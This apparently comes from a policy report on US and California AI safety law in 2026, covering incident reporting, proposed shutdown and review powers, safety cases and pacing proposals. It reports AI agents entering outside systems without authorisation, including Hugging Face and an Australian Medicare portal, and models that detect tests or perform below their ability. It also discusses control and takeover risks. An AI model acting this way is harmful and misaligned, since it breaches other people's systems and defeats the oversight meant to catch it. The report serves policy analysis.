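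If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it confidentially within 15 days of discovering it, and the company could have dated the discovery to July. Its public announcement would then have come at about the time the report was due. Newsom's expert panel recommended in November that the state cut the deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would have brought the report forward by at most 13 days, whereas OpenAI took about two months after the first sign of trouble to understand it. A shorter deadline would not reduce that delay, but a duty to monitor tests and to investigate unexplained outside traffic within a set number of days might. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

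The public still has no full account of what happened in May. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who opened an investigation in September, can ask the questions the two groups could not. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena for more information about the company's cybersecurity incidents, and in November Bonta sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents. Subpoenas and lawsuits are ordinary tools for a prosecutor, but they depend on the prosecutor already knowing that something has happened.

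In June 2026 another OpenAI agent breached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and it might not have learned any sooner if OpenAI had fully complied with SB 53. The breach probably fell below the same threshold, and a report would have gone in confidence to an office in California. The Act allows that office to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments or the victims.

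Most data protection laws don't fill this gap either. They usually require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, because the intruder is normally a criminal who won't report it. When the intruder is an AI agent, its developer may be the only one who knows about the breach. The simplest remedy, which would not delay any product release, is to require developers to tell a system's owner when their agents have entered it without permission.

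Regulators have reason to worry about requiring too many reports, because a small office that receives thousands of trivial ones may miss the serious one. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable. But a rule about unauthorised access to outside systems would probably produce few reports. After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation. This search is also the best evidence that disclosure does some good, because it followed a rival's announcement and found problems nobody outside Anthropic had known about.

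Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that the vetoed S.B. 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He was running for Congress when he said so, and nobody can test the claim. S.B. 1047 would at least have required yearly outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before the agents did. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thinks federal rules would be better.

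### The September accord

The federal government has preferred promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the company heads signed an accord that CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* calls a "statement of principles". In it, the companies committed to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing", that the measures include assessments by internal and external auditors, and that the accord leaves room for later regulation.

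A voluntary accord leaves companies to decide what counts as a robust control, which auditors to invite, how much to show them and what to do when an auditor objects. It gives nobody the power to fine a company that breaks its word. SB 53 also lets companies write most of their own rules, so the main difference is that California can take a company to court for breaking them.

The accord has some value because it covers companies in every state, it required no legislation, and companies that signed it publicly would be embarrassed to back out. An outside auditor with good access could also learn more than a state official reading a summary. But the companies can withdraw when a promise becomes burdensome, which is when the public most needs them to keep it.

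### Who should write the standards?

Critics of disclosure laws mainly object that companies set the standard by which the state judges them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose the rules and that the law only makes them follow through. Two companies with equally dangerous models can therefore promise very different precautions, and the one that promises more takes on greater legal risk.

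Defenders reply that nobody yet knows the right standards. If officials had fixed a list of required safety tests in 2024, they might now be enforcing tests that models detect and exploit. Companies would have spent money on passing them, and the public might have felt safer than it was. When companies use different frameworks, a regulator can also see which precautions catch problems before making any of them compulsory.

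This reply is convincing about technical thresholds, such as the biology test score at which a model needs extra safeguards, but much weaker about basic conduct. Nobody needs another year of research to decide that a developer should keep records of what its agents do during tests, find out why those agents are sending external traffic, or tell a government that one of them has accessed its health system.

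Newsom's panel has moved towards the critics' position. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, says the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and independent testers should check them throughout training and release. The panel also wants wider incident reporting and an emergency shutdown power. CalMatters adds that the panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

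The history of these proposals partly supports the original theory, since evidence from 2026 led officials to propose stricter rules. But the most important evidence came from what OpenAI chose to publish and from the investigators it chose to admit. SB 53 did not require the company to disclose that evidence, and without it California might still lack a reason to change the law.

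## When should a government be able to block or shut down an AI system?

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its published promises, but it gives no official the power to stop a model. Most of the serious federal proposals of late 2026 would create that power. Some would set up a gate, keeping a model off the market until someone outside the company has examined it. Others would create a shutdown power, letting the developer go ahead until an official orders it to stop.

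None of these proposals is law yet. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, can veto any bill that passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for new rules in both parties but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. A shutdown power may have the best chance of becoming law. In October the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

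### Who has to act, and who has to prove what

How strict a proposal would be depends less on its name than on what triggers the power to block or shut down a system, who carries the burden of proof, what happens if the regulator misses its deadline, and whether the power covers models that a company uses only internally.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with frontier models. If the government has to prove danger, models with ambiguous test results will be released and more unsafe models will be approved by mistake, whereas requiring developers to prove safety will keep those models off the market and block more safe ones. A deadline also settles unclear cases, because it determines what happens if the regulator is still undecided.

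| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Burden of proof | If the regulator runs out of time | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Planned release of a model above a secret cyber threshold | None, since the government cannot refuse | Developer goes ahead | Not covered |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, November | Release of a covered model or a substantially changed version | Shared: the NSA makes recommendations and the developer carries them out | Developer may release | Not covered |
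| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, December | Release of an advanced model | Developer needs approval | Model waits | Approval concerns release |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Internal or external deployment, or an emergency | Developer meets government standards; Commerce Secretary decides whether to block | Secretary has to act to block a model | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | House bill, since revised | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Government | Order lapses | Covered |
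| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, July | Reported incident | Government | System keeps running | Not covered |
| Jayapal's charters | Framework | Being an AI company | Company | No charter | A charter covers the whole company |
| California's recommendations | Expert advice, November | Emergency, plus tests during training and release | Developer meets state standards | For legislators to settle | Covered by tests during training |
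| Sanders-Casar ban | Bill in Congress, September | Superintelligence or a listed "precursor" trait | Evidence of safety makes no difference | No case-by-case decision | Covered |

### Review before release

The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as the trade publication MeriTalk notes, so officials could not use it to refuse a release even if a model did terribly in testing. The administration has used other laws to block models. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public for nearly three weeks.

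The American AI Security Act would make the review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to finish. It could extend the review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the agency did not finish in time, the developer could release it anyway.

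Release by default limits the cost of the review. In the earlier invented example, where each day of delay costs the public $10 million, a 30-day check is worth its cost if the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is above 0.058%. Using the full 60 days raises that threshold to about 0.11%. However, an overloaded agency would let through models that nobody had examined. And if the clock starts when a developer files its paperwork, rather than when the NSA has a working copy of the model, a slow handover uses up review time.

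Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, has the opposite default. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which nobody may release an advanced model without approval. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A licensing office that falls behind on reviews blocks even models it has no objection to. The FDA had the same problem after 1962, when Congress removed the time limit on its reviews.

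The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to effectively forbid fully automated AI research. It would be one of the broadest powers any American regulator has over a company's laboratory work, and its effects would depend heavily on who ran CAISI. Most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

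In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to undergo Department of Energy tests before release. Developers would also have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

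### Stopping a model that already exists

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed shutdown procedure. The Commerce Secretary can act on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model presents such a risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for that.
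2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. The Secretary cannot issue another one for the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.
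5. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order. That lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The government formally carries the burden of proof, but the burden is lighter because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, runs the hearing on the Secretary's own order. Apart from constitutional claims, no judge can review the order until it becomes final, and then the court can overturn it only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. A developer could therefore lose its best product for over a month before any outsider had weighed the evidence. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to 10 years in prison.

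Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to a judge before blocking a model, and would cover only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would stop other officials from halting models through separate processes, and the FRONTIER Act names the President as one of those officials. This restriction looks like a response to the June order against Anthropic.

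The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary suspend one use of a model, or its use by one group of customers, and leave the rest alone. Of the protections against false blocks in the bills, this one probably sacrifices the least safety, because a model that is dangerous in the hands of anonymous users may be safe for a hospital to use.

The drawback is the word "imminent". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to step in earlier and make companies fix known weaknesses. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of this criticism. By late July, an official could have argued that agents which had already entered several outside systems posed a foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. In May, a shutdown power would have been useless because even OpenAI had not understood the danger.

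The break-in also shows why it matters whether a law covers internal use. One of the two models the agent used was an advanced internal prototype (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. A review before release would have come too late. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE draft would cover such a model, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not.

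The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold for government action on the systems it does cover. Companies would have to keep a working way to stop their systems and report covered incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast, Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other departments, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of $20 million a day. Keeping a working off switch can be harder than it sounds, because a company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may not know which customers and internal systems depend on the model.

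California's expert panel combined several of these designs in November, when it recommended an emergency shutdown power alongside state standards and independent testing. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as an emergency and how quickly a company could appeal. If they copy the federal bills, they should probably lower the threshold for a shutdown, because testers who work throughout training would often find a problem well before it became imminent.

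### Charters and bans

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charters would control the company instead of the model. Revoking a charter would end the business, which makes it a powerful threat but a clumsy response to one faulty model. Congress would charter the largest companies itself, and because it has no deadline to act, a company could wait years for a vote. Members who voted on individual companies would also be obvious targets for lobbyists.

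Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The best argument for a ban is that every other approach requires someone to distinguish a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one. If nobody can do that, approval after a careful review would still be a guess. Evaluators may also discover too late that a system can outwit its makers if they test it only after training.

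Deciding what to ban is difficult. A definition based on exceeding human intelligence is hard to apply to models that already beat people at some tasks and fail at others, so the bill lists precursors. But the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority. An inspector could look for that, because it is something a company does. But AI already does part of the research at frontier developers, so a law would have to say how much is too much. The SAFE draft leaves that judgement to CAISI, which can revise it but can also get it wrong or give in to pressure.

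### What a test can show

Every design short of a ban relies heavily on tests. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, for example if the model breaks into a well-defended practice network. If the model fails, the testers learn only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. Someone else may get better results from the same model a month later, and a model that recognises the test may perform below its ability.

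Refusals are a little easier to measure, but showing that failures are very rare takes many attempts. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get help with a weapon and the model refuses every time. If real attempts were like those in the test, the testers could be 95% confident that the model complies less than about once in 1,000 attempts. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials.) Showing that it complies less than once in a million would take three million attempts without a failure. Real attackers also differ from a random sample, because they look for whatever works and tell each other when they find it.

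Tests also measure the model, but its danger depends partly on the world around it. A model that finds software flaws does less harm if the software's owners have already fixed them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the private verifiers who assess the largest developers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, counting both the probability and the size of each. That is the right question, and close to the calculation in the earlier example, but laboratory tests don't measure most of the numbers it requires.

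### Safety cases

Besides submitting a model for testing, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The case starts with a claim, for example, that offering the model through the company's own servers will not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack. It then breaks this into smaller claims: that the model cannot give a novice much useful help, that safeguards will block requests for such help if it can, and that the company will notice and cut off the user in time if the safeguards fail. Each claim needs evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them.

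The regulator then only has to find a gap in the argument that the developer cannot close, rather than prove that the model is dangerous. This suits a small agency that knows less than the companies, and it doesn't require officials to choose the right tests years in advance. Representative Celeste Maloy described a similar idea when she and her colleagues published their outline of the SAFE AI Act, saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

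Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Operators must submit a safety case and may not run an installation until the regulator accepts it. But preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", and that the contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved.

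As AI models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are safe. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible safety arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. The simplest is that the system cannot cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, the developer has to argue that its controls would stop the system, that the system can be trusted although it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has vouched for it. The evidence gets weaker from the first kind to the last. A rule that accepts only strong evidence would therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models, and regulators who adopt one should say so openly. Accepting weak evidence, however, risks approving a dangerous system, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

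### Hosted models and released weights

Most people use frontier models on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can close accounts, cancel the keys that other software uses to reach the model, and stop the machines running it. Customers lose access within minutes. If the order turns out to be a mistake, the developer can switch everything back on, and the public loses only some weeks of use. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would normally also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's output, so a developer could not avoid an order by renaming the model.

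None of this works on a model whose weights are public. Each copy runs on its owner's computer without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off. The government could still order the developer to stop distributing the file and press large hosting sites to take it down. But the FRONTIER Act binds only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it doesn't cover a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. An American order also has little practical force against a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights. A government that cannot recall a model is largely left with measures like Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices.

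This suggests a rule that none of the current bills seems to contain. If the government misses its review deadline, the default could depend on how the developer means to release the model. A hosted model could be approved automatically, because the government can still stop it later, while downloadable weights above a dangerous level of capability could be refused. The economics of option value also supports this distinction. Universities and small firms would wait longer for open models, but most open models would be exempt if the rule covered only weights that tests had flagged as dangerous.

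### The argument over a gate

In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues for compulsory checks because the industry has too much profit motive and a collective action problem. Even careful companies have a reason to hurry, because a company that slows down for safety loses ground to one that does not. A compulsory check holds back every domestic rival equally. It also gives the regulator bargaining power, because a company that cannot release its model without a review has a strong reason to cooperate with the reviewers. Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the security clearances and the capacity to do the government's part. This argument is persuasive about weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret.

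Opponents' first objection is that delay does harm. By the 60-day calculation, that harm is real but modest if the possible disaster is large enough. Delay also affects defenders, who want the best model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Giving hospitals, utilities and software companies early access would reduce that harm, and Executive Order 14409 already allows for trusted partners of this kind.

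The objection about foreign competition is more complicated, because the effect of a 30-day review depends on when it happens. If the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind, 30 days could be a large part of the lead. A review before release would delay customers but not researchers, who could keep working on the next model, so each generation would come out a month late and the lag wouldn't grow. A review before internal use could cause delays that add up from one generation to the next, because developers use each model to help build its successor. Supporters of the SAFE draft would say that slowing this process is the point. Anyone who thinks the lead over China matters more has a good reason to prefer an emergency power over internal use to a compulsory review of it.

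Secrecy can do as much commercial damage as delay. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in August five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained about the administration's "black-box" process for limiting access to models. They warned that customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may switch to Chinese ones. The senators supported review but wanted the process to be public and based on a statute. Some of the tests would have to stay secret, because publishing a test for weapons knowledge would show people what to learn, but the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and the appeals process could all be public.

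Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the FRONTIER Act's lighter approach, in which private verifiers would do the regular checking and the Commerce Department would step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. His main reason is that technical standards written into law go out of date. That is a good argument against writing the tests into a statute, but a gate does not require that, and the American AI Security Act leaves the details to regulations.

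A mandatory check depends on the people who run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one proposal for compulsory testing because the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI's staff and tools could keep pace with every frontier release. If, in the invented example, reviewers finish only half of the models in time and the rest are released by default after 60 days, the check catches 30% of dangerous models instead of 60%, while every release is still delayed. The chance of disaster must then be at least about 0.21% per model for the check to be worth having, nearly four times the original figure.

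The reviewers' workload depends mostly on how the law treats updates. With 16 new frontier models a year and 30-day reviews, one or two reviews would be under way at any time. If developers also made four substantial changes to each model, there would be 80 reviews a year, with six or seven under way at once. Each review would need people who understand weapons or hacking as well as AI, and the companies under review pay such people far more than the government does. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, and an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers to watch, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Congress could fund that team before it agrees on any of these bills, and the team would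 make all of them except the ban work better.

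## Can institutions keep up when AI moves faster than law?

Regulators also need rules that still fit AI models when the rules take effect. METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

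### Two speeds

A US agency making a binding rule normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule with its reasons. The White House reviews major rules along the way, and companies can sue afterwards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average.

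The European Union has also been slow to regulate AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start that month too, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

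| Legal process | Time | Doublings at METR's November pace |
|---|---|---|
| Average US workplace safety standard, 1981–2010 | Over 7 years | 23 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to high-risk duties | 6 years 8 months | 22 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 5 years 4 months | 18 |
| Average of 16 US federal rules | About 4 years | 13 |
| Start-up period in the SAFE AI Act draft | 18 months | 5 |
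| California's SB 53, introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 3 |

Nobody knows whether November's pace will last, so the large numbers are only useful for comparing lengths of time. But even the 18 months in the SAFE draft would allow five doublings at that pace, taking models from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, which would take models to about three months of work instead. California moved quickly partly because SB 53 let companies write most of their own rules.

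Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the METR trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI for work that is messier than a test. The tasks that OpenAI's models could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict. This is good evidence about how soon AI can replace researchers. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can try a hundred times and may need to succeed only once.

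### Rules that adapt

The usual way to keep a law up to date is to write a goal into the statute and let an agency set the standards. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air pollution limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The agency has since tightened several limits without asking Congress to change the goal. The SAFE AI Act draft has a similar structure, with government safety standards for AI models. But an agency still has to go through slow rulemaking each time it changes a standard, and a vague goal lets the next president's appointees decide that it requires very little.

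Legislators can also require scheduled reviews. The Clean Air Act calls for one every five years, but the EPA has often missed the deadline, and environmental groups have sued to make it act. For AI, even an on-time review can come too late. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they updated the first International AI Safety Report early, nine months after publishing it in January 2025. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25%. Most of the progress did not need larger training runs, so a yearly review that looked only at computing thresholds could have missed it.

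An expiry date makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it. That limits how long a bad rule can survive, which partly answers the Collingridge dilemma, but it also lets opponents end a good rule by blocking its renewal. In July 2023 the US government's authority to inspect high-risk chemical plants for security against terrorism lapsed. The House had voted almost unanimously to renew the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote.

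Expiry dates work better on permissions than on protections such as safety laws. An AI agent stops working if its owner forgets to renew its permission, but the danger continues if Congress forgets to renew a safety law. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner, a stated purpose and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey, which they call rough, in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved.

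Setting a trigger in advance avoids most of the delay, because the legal work is done before it is needed. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do this, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help, and delay release if the safeguards are not ready. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule.

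But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a rule of this kind moves discretion, rather than removing it, to whoever defines the trigger and checks whether a model has reached it. A trigger is also only as reliable as the test behind it. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected that AI companies had largely defined the thresholds themselves. Their examples also show that triggers can have some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger security in place for Claude Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model posed major new risks.

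Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggested developing safety rules the way AI companies develop products, by releasing a rough version early and improving it often. He argued that mature research could take decades, so critics should ask how often a company revises its plan and whether it settles its open questions. This approach is sensible for a company's own plan but harder to apply to a law, because it is unfair to fine a company under a rule that lawmakers expect to replace in six months. A regulator could keep rough rules as guidance and attach penalties only to the parts that have worked well in practice.

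### What US courts allow

Regulators who cannot wait for a new law often try to stretch an old one, and the Supreme Court has made this harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected the EPA's use of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. An agency now needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. In February 2026, the Court ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not let President Trump impose tariffs.

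The forecasting group AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make companies slow frontier development with little setup time. That may be true in practice, but if challenged, the government would have to show a court which statute allows it. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large models relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Using the same law to license models would be a much bigger step and would probably draw a lawsuit.

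Export controls are the fastest power the government already has, and among those with the fewest protections against misuse, because Congress has exempted them from the ordinary rulemaking steps and from most court review. This helps explain how the administration could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

Congress can still give an agency room to adapt if it does so explicitly. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that a statute may leave some decisions to an agency, and in 2025 it upheld a broad grant of power to the Federal Communications Commission because Congress had supplied principles to guide it. A frontier AI statute should therefore list what the agency may change without new legislation, such as thresholds, tests and waiting times. It should also specify how quickly the agency may act in an emergency, because courts read the general exception for urgent rules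 narrowly.

### Slowing AI to the speed of checking

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slowing the technology instead. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress since about that summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

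Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to start before legislators because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and add two direct limits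 on speed.

**Embedded evaluators** would check from inside a company whether it follows the safety practices it describes. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but at its own discretion and with far less independence than bank examiners have. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

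Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn these evaluators into supervisors. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none could cut off a critic's funding. A supervisor who does not report to the chief executive could halt a short list of actions, including very large training runs and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. They think a contract would be enough at first. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members and could expel them. Statutes later took over. But a laboratory could escape the supervisor by leaving the contract, so the arrangement would eventually need a law.

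Under a **waiting period**, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days after a company trains it. An agency could lengthen the wait. The company could still sell the model during that time, so an unnecessary wait would harm hospitals and software firms much less than an unnecessary block on release.

The government could have a regulator block the training or use of any model that reaches a set capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

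Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will hold each new frontier model back from capabilities research for 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic says no safety incident prompted the delay, and that moving staff to security work helped it find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

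### How much time would this buy?

Making a company wait before it uses a new model delays its research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the current model doubles the speed of research and the new one would make it two and a half times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 150. The new model can do the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days, so the wait delays research by 12 days. The delay is longer if the new model is a bigger improvement, and delays add up over several generations of models.

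Two sets of forecasts quantify this. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026) used that group's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the two sets are not independent evidence.

| Measure | Lifland's median forecast | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
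|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months later; 3.5–5 months later | 126 days |

The training delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's argument for pacing was that an extra year or two would help, but on these forecasts his waiting period would provide less than half a year.

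### Publishing two clocks

A fixed wait of 60 or 90 days is also arbitrary, because nobody has shown that it is long enough to check a new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish two numbers for every generation of models, the time to build and the time to check. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined beforehand.

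The comparison would show what they call "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on a new model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. If a company finishes a model every three months and a review takes five, work on the third model begins two months before the review of the first is complete. Reviews don't have to take the same time as development, and a long review can still be a bad one. Each laboratory would therefore also publish, in advance, a list of what reviewers must finish before the next big step.

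Companies could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the difficult questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reducing this risk by having an outside supervisor keep both clocks and the raw records. Until such a supervisor exists, a laboratory could publish its own numbers and definitions. This is the easiest of the proposals to adopt because it would not require the laboratory to slow down or reveal how its models work. Legislators could then base the length of a waiting period on actual measurements.

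### Objections to pacing

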